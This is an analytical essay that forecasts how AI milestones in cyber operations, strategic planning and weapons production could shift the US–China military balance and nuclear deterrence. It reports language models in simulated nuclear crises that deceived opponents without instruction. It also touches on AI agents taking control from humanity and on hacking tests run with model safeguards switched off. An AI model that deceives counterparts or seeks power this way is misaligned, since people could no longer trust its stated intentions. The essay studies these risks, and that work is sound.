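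These possibilities make superintelligence a better milestone for forecasting a sudden shift, but they don't all need AI that powerful. In *AI 2027* the Pentagon gains its advantage in cyberwarfare from AI that is slightly worse than the best human hackers. A few small drones might frighten a government into concessions even if they couldn't hold territory or stop an invasion. The argument for superintelligence is strongest for weapons that are too hard for people or weaker AI to invent but easy to make in small numbers. Nobody knows whether such weapons exist, so a forecaster has to give them some probability without knowing what they would be.

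### Which effects each milestone dates

Superintelligence is the better milestone for forecasting when new kinds of weapons, prototypes, and anything that works through software or in small numbers will arrive. Military research in general could speed up once AI matches the efforts of human researchers, so superintelligence probably isn't the best starting point for that. Automated production is the better milestone for superiority in a long conventional war, because each side has to keep replacing what it loses. The useful threshold for such a war is well below Cotra's production supremacy, and perhaps closer to her production parity, the point at which losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.

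A strategic monopoly may depend on both milestones. Aschenbrenner's own account of how a state might neutralise a rival's nuclear forces includes inventing better sensors and building thousands of interceptors for each missile. If a state needs both, the later milestone determines when it could gain a monopoly.

Forecasts conditioned on the two milestones can also differ on which country gains. Suppose the United States reaches superintelligence in 2030 and China in 2031, but China automates most of its military production in 2033 and the United States not until 2036. The United States might briefly have an advantage from a few new weapons, and could win a short war against China with them. By 2035 China might be making far more of everything, including copies of the American weapons. Forecasters who conditioned only on superintelligence would expect the balance to move towards the United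 States, while those who conditioned only on production would expect it to move towards China, and both could be right a few years apart.

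## The case for conditioning on autonomous cyber operations

An AI that breaks into computer networks needs no factories, so its owner could use it against a rival almost as soon as it works. Some people therefore expect autonomous cyber operations to shift the military balance first. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon sees an advantage in cyberwarfare well before superintelligence arrives.

The main reason to condition on this milestone is that it would affect the military balance soon after it was reached. A state with an AI hacker can run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas a state with a better missile has to build thousands of them. Modern armed forces also use software to plan flights, order spare parts, share the positions of enemy units and guide weapons, so a country that disabled this software could beat forces that appeared stronger.

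AI can also learn to hack early. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects some of AI's largest and earliest effects in this area, because developers can easily generate training data by running experiments or letting AI systems attack and defend against each other. An AI can usually check whether it has broken in, and AI does best on work it can check. Developers may not need to aim for this skill. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

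### A disabling first strike

Mitre uses the term "splendid first cyber strike" for a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to reply in kind. The phrase echoes a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys the enemy's missiles before they can be launched. He expects this ability to come from AGI, but an AI could be superb at finding and exploiting security flaws without being AGI. It might, for example, be unable to run a supply depot.

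An attacker has to reach vulnerable computers as well as find their flaws, and armed forces keep some of their most important computers on networks with no connection to the internet. An AI in a distant data centre can't attack such a network until a person or a piece of equipment gives it access.

The attack also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose the enemy could retaliate from any of 50 networks, and each intrusion has an independent 95% chance of working. All 50 intrusions will work only about 8% of the time. The chance rises to about 60% if each intrusion is 99% reliable, and to 95% if each is 99.9% reliable. The attacker can't rehearse on the real networks without risking discovery, so it may not know how reliable its attack is.

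A victim that notices the first intrusion can also disconnect its other networks, so the attacker has to get in early, stay hidden, and then act on every network at once. A human team that broke into one network a week would need about a year to get into all 50. If routine updates closed 5% of the team's openings each month, the first opening would have only a 54% chance of lasting the year.

AI could make the timing much easier because 50 copies could attack 50 networks on the same day. But copying also helps the victim, since a state that lost 49 of its 50 data centres could still run its own AI hackers from the last one or from rented computers abroad. Even a successful strike would leave the enemy with its conventional forces and, unless it also disabled nuclear command systems, its nuclear forces.

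A less ambitious attack could still be valuable. Blinding a rival's radars for two days might be enough to get a fleet across a strait, and the attacker would need to break into far fewer networks.

### What AI could do in the 2026 tests

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack without help. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. The table shows the results since then, with the spring figures from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

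| Results published | Model | Cyber range | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
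| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April failure on Cooling Tower was weak evidence that AI couldn't attack industrial equipment because, according to AISI, the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold a year instead of nearly threefold. AISI found that later models exceeded its earlier trends.

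Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Testers had planted a weak route in the earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that Zero Energy had no planted route, so the models had to find their own way in. Both Astra models did original security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

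The attacks were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, the five-hour one in the headline, cost about $50. Lohn notes that published estimates of what human-run cyber operations cost differ by a factor of a million, so it is hard to say how much a government would save.

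### How far the December result goes

Four conditions of the Zero Energy test affect its military meaning. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes them:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network had automatic security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login details.
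- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The missing safeguards matter a great deal for judging what criminals can do with a public chatbot, but much less for a forecast about great powers, because a government could get a version without safeguards from a company, train its own or steal one.

The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. A disabling first strike requires attackers to stay hidden until they act, and the test did not measure whether the models could do this. Because of the setup error, the result is also better evidence of what AI can do inside a network than of whether it can get in. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately.

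Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also weaker evidence of reliability than they look. A model that succeeded only 80% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. At that rate, its chance of breaking into all 50 networks in the earlier example would be about one in 70,000.

On the other hand, AISI describes the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. More computing time improves performance, and a government could spend far more than $168 on an important target.

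OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber ability, the top level in its safety framework, gives forecasters a milestone they can check. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical, because the models planned and completed such an attack.

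The ability to break into many real systems is more relevant to a first strike, and the evidence on that ability is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category. A forecaster who says only that AI has reached "Critical" could therefore be describing a model that still fails against the best-protected systems.

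### Codebreaking

AI has also become good at finding weaknesses in encryption, which is a different skill from breaking into networks. It can help even where hackers can't get in, because a state can intercept an encrypted radio message without touching the enemy's computers.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that are meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days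 After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the discovery had no immediate military effect.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The main result is a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break current US standards, but it expects the attack to improve. The other three papers help defenders by supporting the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December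 2026).

Armed forces may have more to fear from a discovery that outsiders can't examine. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that the NCSC confirmed unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use and said they were separate from Anthropic's lattice work. That week, US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Until the details are public, outsiders can't tell which military systems, if any, are exposed.

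The date of a codebreaking breakthrough is a poor starting point for a forecast because the delay before it matters militarily varies so much. A mathematical result can expose a rival's messages the day someone finds it, or it can be useless for years because nobody uses the broken system or owns a big enough quantum computer.

### How long a cyber lead would last

A country that leads in cyber ability may not lead for long. In July, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. By October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

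If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by around June 2027. But it may not hold, as AISI warned against using its July finding to predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A comparison of published models also leaves out whatever American and Chinese intelligence agencies have built for themselves.

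A six-month lead is worth more in cyber operations than in manufacturing because the leader can use it immediately. But the leader would have to act quickly or lose its chance, which could make a crisis more dangerous even if neither side was planning a war.

Open models also spread the ability beyond the great powers. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) expect AI hackers to give smaller states a cheap way to disrupt or deter larger ones. Writing in early 2025, they thought a single AI agent able to replace a skilled human was probably a decade or more away, and the Zero Energy result came less than two years later.

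### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. For example, an attacker can choose when to strike, but a defender designs the network, can watch everything on it and may have several layers of protection. Lohn concludes that AI will affect these factors differently and that no single answer applies to all of cyber conflict.

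The practitioners in the IST survey expect AI to help attackers first, though they are optimistic about AI-enabled defence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 90% of respondents rated the use of AI to find and weaponise software flaws a high or critical risk, and 52% called it critical. Only 23% said the same of new attack techniques. Asked where AI offered the US military the most, 73% chose cyber defence, the most common answer. Respondents most often named speed of response as the gap in defences against AI threats.

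They answered before the Astra tests, but the NCSC's Dave Chismon reached a similar view in September. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This may be because defenders need reliability and face more bureaucracy, both of which are on Lohn's list. An attacker can try again if its AI makes a mistake, but a mistake by a defender's AI might shut down an air-traffic system.

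Oesch and colleagues trained an attacking agent and a defending agent in turn to test how the contest between attackers and defenders might develop. After retraining, each agent learned to cope with the other's improvements. This suggests that neither side's lead has to be permanent, but real defenders have to install their improvements on thousands of machines, some of which they can't switch off. The team also warns that defenders may fall behind if AI can invent new attacks within minutes. However, defenders have some new options, because they can sometimes recognise an AI intruder and trick it into failing.

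Even if AI clearly favoured attackers, the balance between the United States and China might not change, because each country both attacks and defends. Any advantage would go to the country that depends less on vulnerable networks. Lohn notes that a less advanced nation could use cheap cyber tools to threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one. The balance could therefore shift against the United States despite an American lead in AI hacking, if its forces were easier to disrupt than China's.

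### Temporary effects and past wars

Sceptics also doubt that cyberattacks can decide wars. Lohn reports that many analysts consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, and that cyber operations had a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where Russian forces preferred conventional weapons. Engineers can often restore a hacked computer from a backup, whereas a bombed bridge has to be rebuilt.

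Oesch and colleagues point out that cyber weapons also work well only once, or until defenders learn of the threat and fix the flaw they exploit. Stockpiling them is therefore risky, and threatening to use them is awkward, because a state that demonstrates its weapon may show the enemy how to stop it. Nuclear weapons don't have this problem, which is one reason they are much better for coercion.

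Supporters of the cyber milestone can reply that AI could quickly replace cyber weapons that defenders have made useless. If an AI finds ten usable flaws a month and defenders take a month to close each one, its owner will have about ten available at any time. If AI also helps defenders close each flaw in half a month, the stock falls to about five. The advantage depends on how fast attackers find flaws and defenders close them, so past wars fought with a few expensive, handmade cyber weapons may be a poor guide.

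A temporary effect can also be enough if other forces are ready to exploit it, as in the example of the blinded radars. But a state with excellent AI hackers and no ships near the strait would gain very little from blinding the radars for two days, so the lag for this kind of attack includes the time needed to prepare the other forces.

The history of cyber operations gives more reason to doubt a disabling first strike than to doubt cyber operations in general. Russia, a capable state, invaded Ukraine without a decisive cyberattack, but it did not have hundreds of AI hackers that could each attack a network for a few hundred dollars.

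### If the milestone has already passed

By some definitions, AI passed this milestone in the summer of 2026. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained access to real systems during security evaluations, though mostly by basic means such as using exposed login details. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think the incidents of July and August showed that AI could hack autonomously from start to finish. A stricter forecaster might choose November, when GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy, or wait until a model beats a network with human defenders.

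If cyber AI has immediate effects, some should be visible soon after the milestone. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The attackers were exploiting old, familiar weaknesses, and their AI tools gave them no ability that typical attackers lacked.

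That affects security, and it fits the survey, whose respondents worried more about faster exploitation than about new techniques. But it is not a shift in the military balance, and no publicly known event of 2026 suggests that AI hackers have caused one.

Cyber operations may affect the military balance in ways that stay hidden. Britain kept its breaking of Germany's Enigma messages secret for decades, and a state with access to its rival's networks today would have the same reason for silence. AI hackers may help most with espionage at first. But a forecaster who relies on hidden effects has to say what would eventually reveal them, such as surprising equipment failures in a crisis. Otherwise, no evidence could count against the forecast.

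The lag may be longer than supporters thought. Governments may hesitate to let AI attack without supervision, and 67% of the IST respondents wanted a ban on autonomous cyber operations. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in its headline that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. On that estimate, the most serious attacks could come as late as 2028, by which time the automated coder and perhaps AGI may also have arrived.

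A forecaster should also become less confident with each month that passes without a visible shift in the balance. Suppose she had given a 60% chance that this milestone would visibly shift the balance within a year, with each month equally likely. If the milestone passed in July 2026, five months without a shift should have lowered her estimate to about 47% by December. If a stricter definition puts the milestone in November, one month without a shift should have lowered it only to about 58%. The stricter definition therefore keeps her estimate higher for now, but she would still have to abandon the forecast by the end of 2027 if the balance hadn't visibly moved.

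## The case for conditioning on strategic planning

Strategic planning is a plausible milestone because better planning could shift the military balance before any new weapons arrive. If an AI planned better than any human staff, a state could use its existing ships, aircraft and hackers more effectively. Blinding a rival's radars for two days, for example, achieves little unless someone has planned what the fleet will do in that time.

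### Strategically superhuman agents

The online post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which it defines as "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". Leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen have the skills its author has in mind. They predict what others will do, persuade them, build coalitions, and make plans spanning years, which they revise as events require.

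The author rejects AGI and superintelligence as milestones because both terms leave open which abilities matter. An AI that beat people at everything would also beat them at strategy, but it would need many irrelevant abilities too, and some of those may be harder to achieve. For example, a strategic AI doesn't need to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, because it can pay or persuade a person to do it. Automated AI research might not be enough to produce strategic skill, since an AI that improved itself very quickly would get little practice with real people. The author considers this possibility implausible, and concedes that strategic planning is as vague a milestone as the others.

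In the comments, one reader suggests that humanity would not yet have lost if a small agent were running on a laptop outside anyone's control, with little money and little achieved. The author replies that this agent would not qualify, because the definition covers taking action as well as reasoning about it. The agent would need enough resources to rival the most capable human groups. The reader still doubts that clever strategists are very powerful without a lot of resources, but grants that one with $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

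The post is about humanity losing control to AI. Its milestone is easier to reach when a forecaster applies it to rivalry between states. A government that uses an AI planner already has money, allies and an army, so the AI doesn't have to acquire them. The AI also doesn't have to act on its own if commanders follow its advice.

It also changes whether resources should count as part of a planner's ability. If an army counts, a mediocre planner with American forces will outscore a brilliant one with Denmark's, and the milestone will mostly measure the forces. A military forecaster should therefore compare planners who command equal forces, then account for the forces each one actually has.

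Another reader objected that people will use AI themselves, so the best human groups will keep improving and AI may never overtake them. The author accepted that the human standard would rise. Forecasts of the military balance should use that rising standard, because an AI planner gives its owner an advantage only if it plans better than the rival's actual staff, including any AI they use.

### Trials against human staff

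The US Air Force has compared AI and human planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. The machines were about as accurate as the people.

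In the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force team brought tools for drawing up "courses of action", which set out the steps of a mission such as an airstrike or the protection of a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account, reports that AI did this in under a minute, while American, British and Canadian personnel typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the humans' plans.

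The comparison favours the AI because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, on a task the organisers deliberately made hard for people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that participants had one hour to solve unfamiliar problems under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The best tools retained every detail from the 20 or so pages of briefing documents, while people forgot some. But the company behind the winning tool had first reorganised the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them.

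Drawing up courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by about 7%. AI may speed up the other steps too, but none of the tools was ready for operational use.

A trial of a complete staff task found a smaller gain. Planning teams that used AI in Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme, analysed missions 36% faster than control groups, and their work was at least as good, according to material about an eBook by the company Scale AI, relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because the item attributes it to an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

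These trials measured whether AI can quickly produce usable plans, not whether those plans would beat an enemy. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that a plan in the Las Vegas experiment counted as valid if it could work given constraints such as fuel and the available forces. An airstrike can pass that test and still fail because the enemy expected it.

Most Western forces also separate tactics from strategy. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes an operational level of command between them, which turns strategic objectives into tactical actions. The DASH problems were close to the tactical level. An AI that planned every airstrike perfectly might still not help a government judge which war aims were achievable or when to stop fighting.

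### Language models in simulated crises

Simulated crises come closer to strategy because the opponent makes choices too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three language models played the leaders of fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the 18 games between different models. Each model also played one game against itself.

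| Model | Games without a deadline (won–lost) | Games with a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The models deceived each other without being told to. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which made it look reliable. Once a crisis became nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt even though they could see its record.

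The models were worse at predicting when an opponent would change its behavior. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real attack, but still failed to predict one.

The models were also oddly rigid. None chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing, though a good strategist sometimes gives something up. But GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice because the game simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more extreme one.

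Payne's games can't show whether AI is better than people at strategy, because no people played. He cites a 2024 experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The reversal in the table may also be partly due to the scenarios, which differed between the games with deadlines and those without. Much more capable models have since replaced the three he tested.

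*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) measures how often models make the same choices as people in training exercises when given the same briefings and options. This helps check whether AI can stand in for people in an exercise, but it can't detect a superhuman strategist, which would have to disagree with the humans at least sometimes.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The US military used AI-assisted planning on a large scale in the 2026 war on Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

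On 28 February, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress, but the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings on the strike in late November.

Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke to American reporters. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, describes a site that American intelligence had listed as military years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir's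 spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) mentions only AI as a cause in its headline, but the article also lists old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and retired general David Petraeus's view that a person made the final decision. These accounts could all be true if a person approved a recommendation based on outdated data.

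The strike suggests to forecasters that faster planning can just move the delay to the next step. If an analyst needs half an hour to check a target against recent images, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. A staff with only 100 hours to spare can either check a fifth of them properly or give each one six minutes. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September similarly warned that AI could select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

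The war provides less evidence about the balance between great powers. The United States had far stronger forces than Iran with or without Maven, and nobody can rerun the campaign without Maven to measure its effect.

### What limits an army

Sceptics of this milestone argue that armies seldom fail for lack of plans. A better plan may waste fewer shells, but it helps little once they run out. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the practitioners in the IST survey what would help or hinder the US military in adopting AI, and the answers were mostly about institutions. The most common theme was the workforce. Respondents wanted one that understands what AI can and can't do, and said the government was short of the necessary experts. Many called data the main technical obstacle, because it sits in separate systems and under different classification rules. About a quarter of the answers about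 constraints blamed slow procurement.

These opinions are about military AI in general, but the cases above support the one about data. The maker of the best tool in Las Vegas had to clean up the briefing first, and the information that might have saved the school sat in an unconnected system for seven years. Adoption also looks slow from inside the Pentagon, where Canter (2026) wrote in September, in *Automating the Action Officer*, that you wouldn't know a revolution in automating office work was under way. If these are the limits, a much better planner would change little until the military fixed them.

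An enemy will also adapt. Weisiger's point that opponents learn to be unpredictable matters most here, because a planner is useful only if it can predict what the other side will do. GPT-5.2 won several of Payne's games after its opponents had come to predict restraint. Real enemies can also give the planner false information or cut it off. The Cipher Brief notes that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly try to break.

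### More from the same forces

Supporters can reply that even ordinary plans are more useful if they arrive sooner. Suppose an air force needs six hours to plan each wave of attacks and another six to fly it and service the aircraft. Halving the planning time shortens the cycle from twelve hours to nine, so the same aircraft can fly a third more missions. That gain disappears if the supply of missiles is the limit, since the air force would only run out of them sooner. Faster planning might also let a state strike first, though the advantage of doing so is uncertain.

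AI could also make headquarters harder to destroy. Richards and Arrington expect smaller staffs to disperse more easily and give off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. They add that a small staff has fewer people to fall back on if it loses its network or a key officer.

On this argument, the side that puts AI to use faster has the advantage, even if its models are slightly worse. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month lead in models can vanish quickly if the rival is better at using AI to speed up its operations. But speed also brings risks. In the IST survey, 62% of respondents put decision cycles too fast for human command among their top three concerns about military AI, and this concern ranked first overall.

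Faster planning is therefore a military gain that has probably begun, but it comes in small steps and depends on the rest of the military system. Better strategy could matter much more, but the public evidence for it is still thin. A forecaster who conditions on "AI planning" needs to specify whether she means faster planning or better strategy.

### A result that would count

A fair test of strategic planning would be a long series of war games between a side that follows an AI's plans and a side led by the best available human staff, who could use the AI tools already in service. Both sides would command equal forces, so a difference in resources could not explain the results. The AI would have to work from raw, partly false information and cope when the enemy cut its communications. The human side would keep the same staff throughout so that they could learn and exploit the AI's habits.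 Some games should have deadlines and others should not, because deadlines mattered so much in Payne's games.

*WARBENCH* (2026) warns that rewarding an AI for enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating the mistakes of past wars of attrition. The organisers should instead give each side a political aim beforehand and score it on whether it achieved that aim with acceptable losses.

A reasonable threshold would be for the AI to win 65 of 100 games, counted only after the human side has had time to adapt. If the two sides were evenly matched, the AI would do that well in fewer than one in 500 such series. None of the trials described here was designed this way, so on the public evidence AI has not yet reached the milestone.

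The organisers could then shrink the AI's forces until it won only half the games. If that took a 20% cut in aircraft, its planning would be worth having 25% more aircraft, at least in that kind of war. A forecaster could compare this figure with the real balance. Such a planner could reverse the result against a rival with 10% more aircraft, but probably not against one with twice as many, or one with an equally good planner.

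## Which capabilities could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state whose AI gave it better hackers, more factories or the ability to win a war with fewer aircraft would still have to worry about its opponent's nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could let one great power dominate another if it undermined nuclear deterrence, but probably not otherwise.

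### What retaliation requires

To retaliate after a nuclear attack, a country needs surviving weapons, a way to order their use, and missiles or bombers that can reach the attacker. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* therefore counts surviving command systems as part of a second-strike capability.

The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places. American politicians rejected that option because the public would not want nuclear weapons on the highways. Attackers already know where the silos are, so the missiles hidden on submarines and trucks are the main obstacle to a disarming strike.

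Lalwani lists three ways to defeat retaliation. An attacker could destroy all the weapons in a "splendid first strike", disable the command networks, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim launches. Dan Hendrycks suggested to The Washington Times (2025) that superintelligence might produce a new anti-missile system or "transparent oceans" where submarines could no longer hide. But some of these methods might need much less than superintelligence, and others might need many factories as well as superintelligence.

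### Finding submarines

Suppose a country has 10 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average the attacker misses one, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, the attacker needs about a 99% chance of finding each. It also has to sink the submarines it finds. If it has a 90% chance of finding each submarine and a 90% chance of sinking each one it finds, its chance of destroying the whole fleet is about 12%.

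The chances of finding each submarine might not be independent. If a new sensor reveals either every submarine or none, the attacker has a 90% chance of finding all ten and a 10% chance of facing the entire fleet. The attacker's odds are better than if the chances were independent, but attacking would still be a terrible gamble.

The least demanding way for AI to help find submarines would be to analyse data that navies already collect. It could combine sonar recordings with satellite images of faint wakes and readings from magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls. This is pattern recognition, so it might not require AGI. But no analysis can recover a signal the sensors never picked up. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

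More sensors would help an attacker find submarines, but Winter-Levy thinks it would take an enormous number of underwater drones to make even part of the ocean transparent. Some of the drones would have to operate where the enemy could sabotage them. The relevant milestone for this approach is automated production.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), the policy researcher Govind Pimpale is more optimistic about the attacker's chances. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, and others that use pulses of light to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface. The light pulses work only in clear weather, and both kinds of satellite would see a submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make those drones much better at operating alone.

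New science could also make submarines easier to detect. Pruet and colleagues give the example of superconductors, which can detect the tiny magnetic disturbances that metal hulls cause but need extreme cold. A material that superconducts at higher temperatures would make it more practical to spread detectors across the sea. AI shows some promise in the search for one, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. A forecaster who expects submarines to become easy to find this way should watch for AI that speeds up physics, and then for the factories to build the detectors.

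Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, even this advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike. Navies can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could hide missile submarines in lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't follow.

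### Finding mobile missiles

Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable to better analysis alone. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training an AI to recognise them.

An attacker doesn't need to know a mobile launcher's exact location, because it can bombard the whole area where the launcher might be with nuclear warheads. Thirty minutes after a satellite last detected it, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle is about 79 square kilometres. Faster analysis of satellite data could therefore make an attack practical with far fewer warheads.

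The same geometry helps the defender, since doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area. Lalwani mentions two other countermeasures, netting over roads and dummy launchers, and neither requires advanced AI. A country with 100 launchers and 400 convincing dummies would force the attacker to aim at 500 vehicles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, puts China's whole arsenal at about 600 warheads, so a Chinese strike on such a force would use up most of them.

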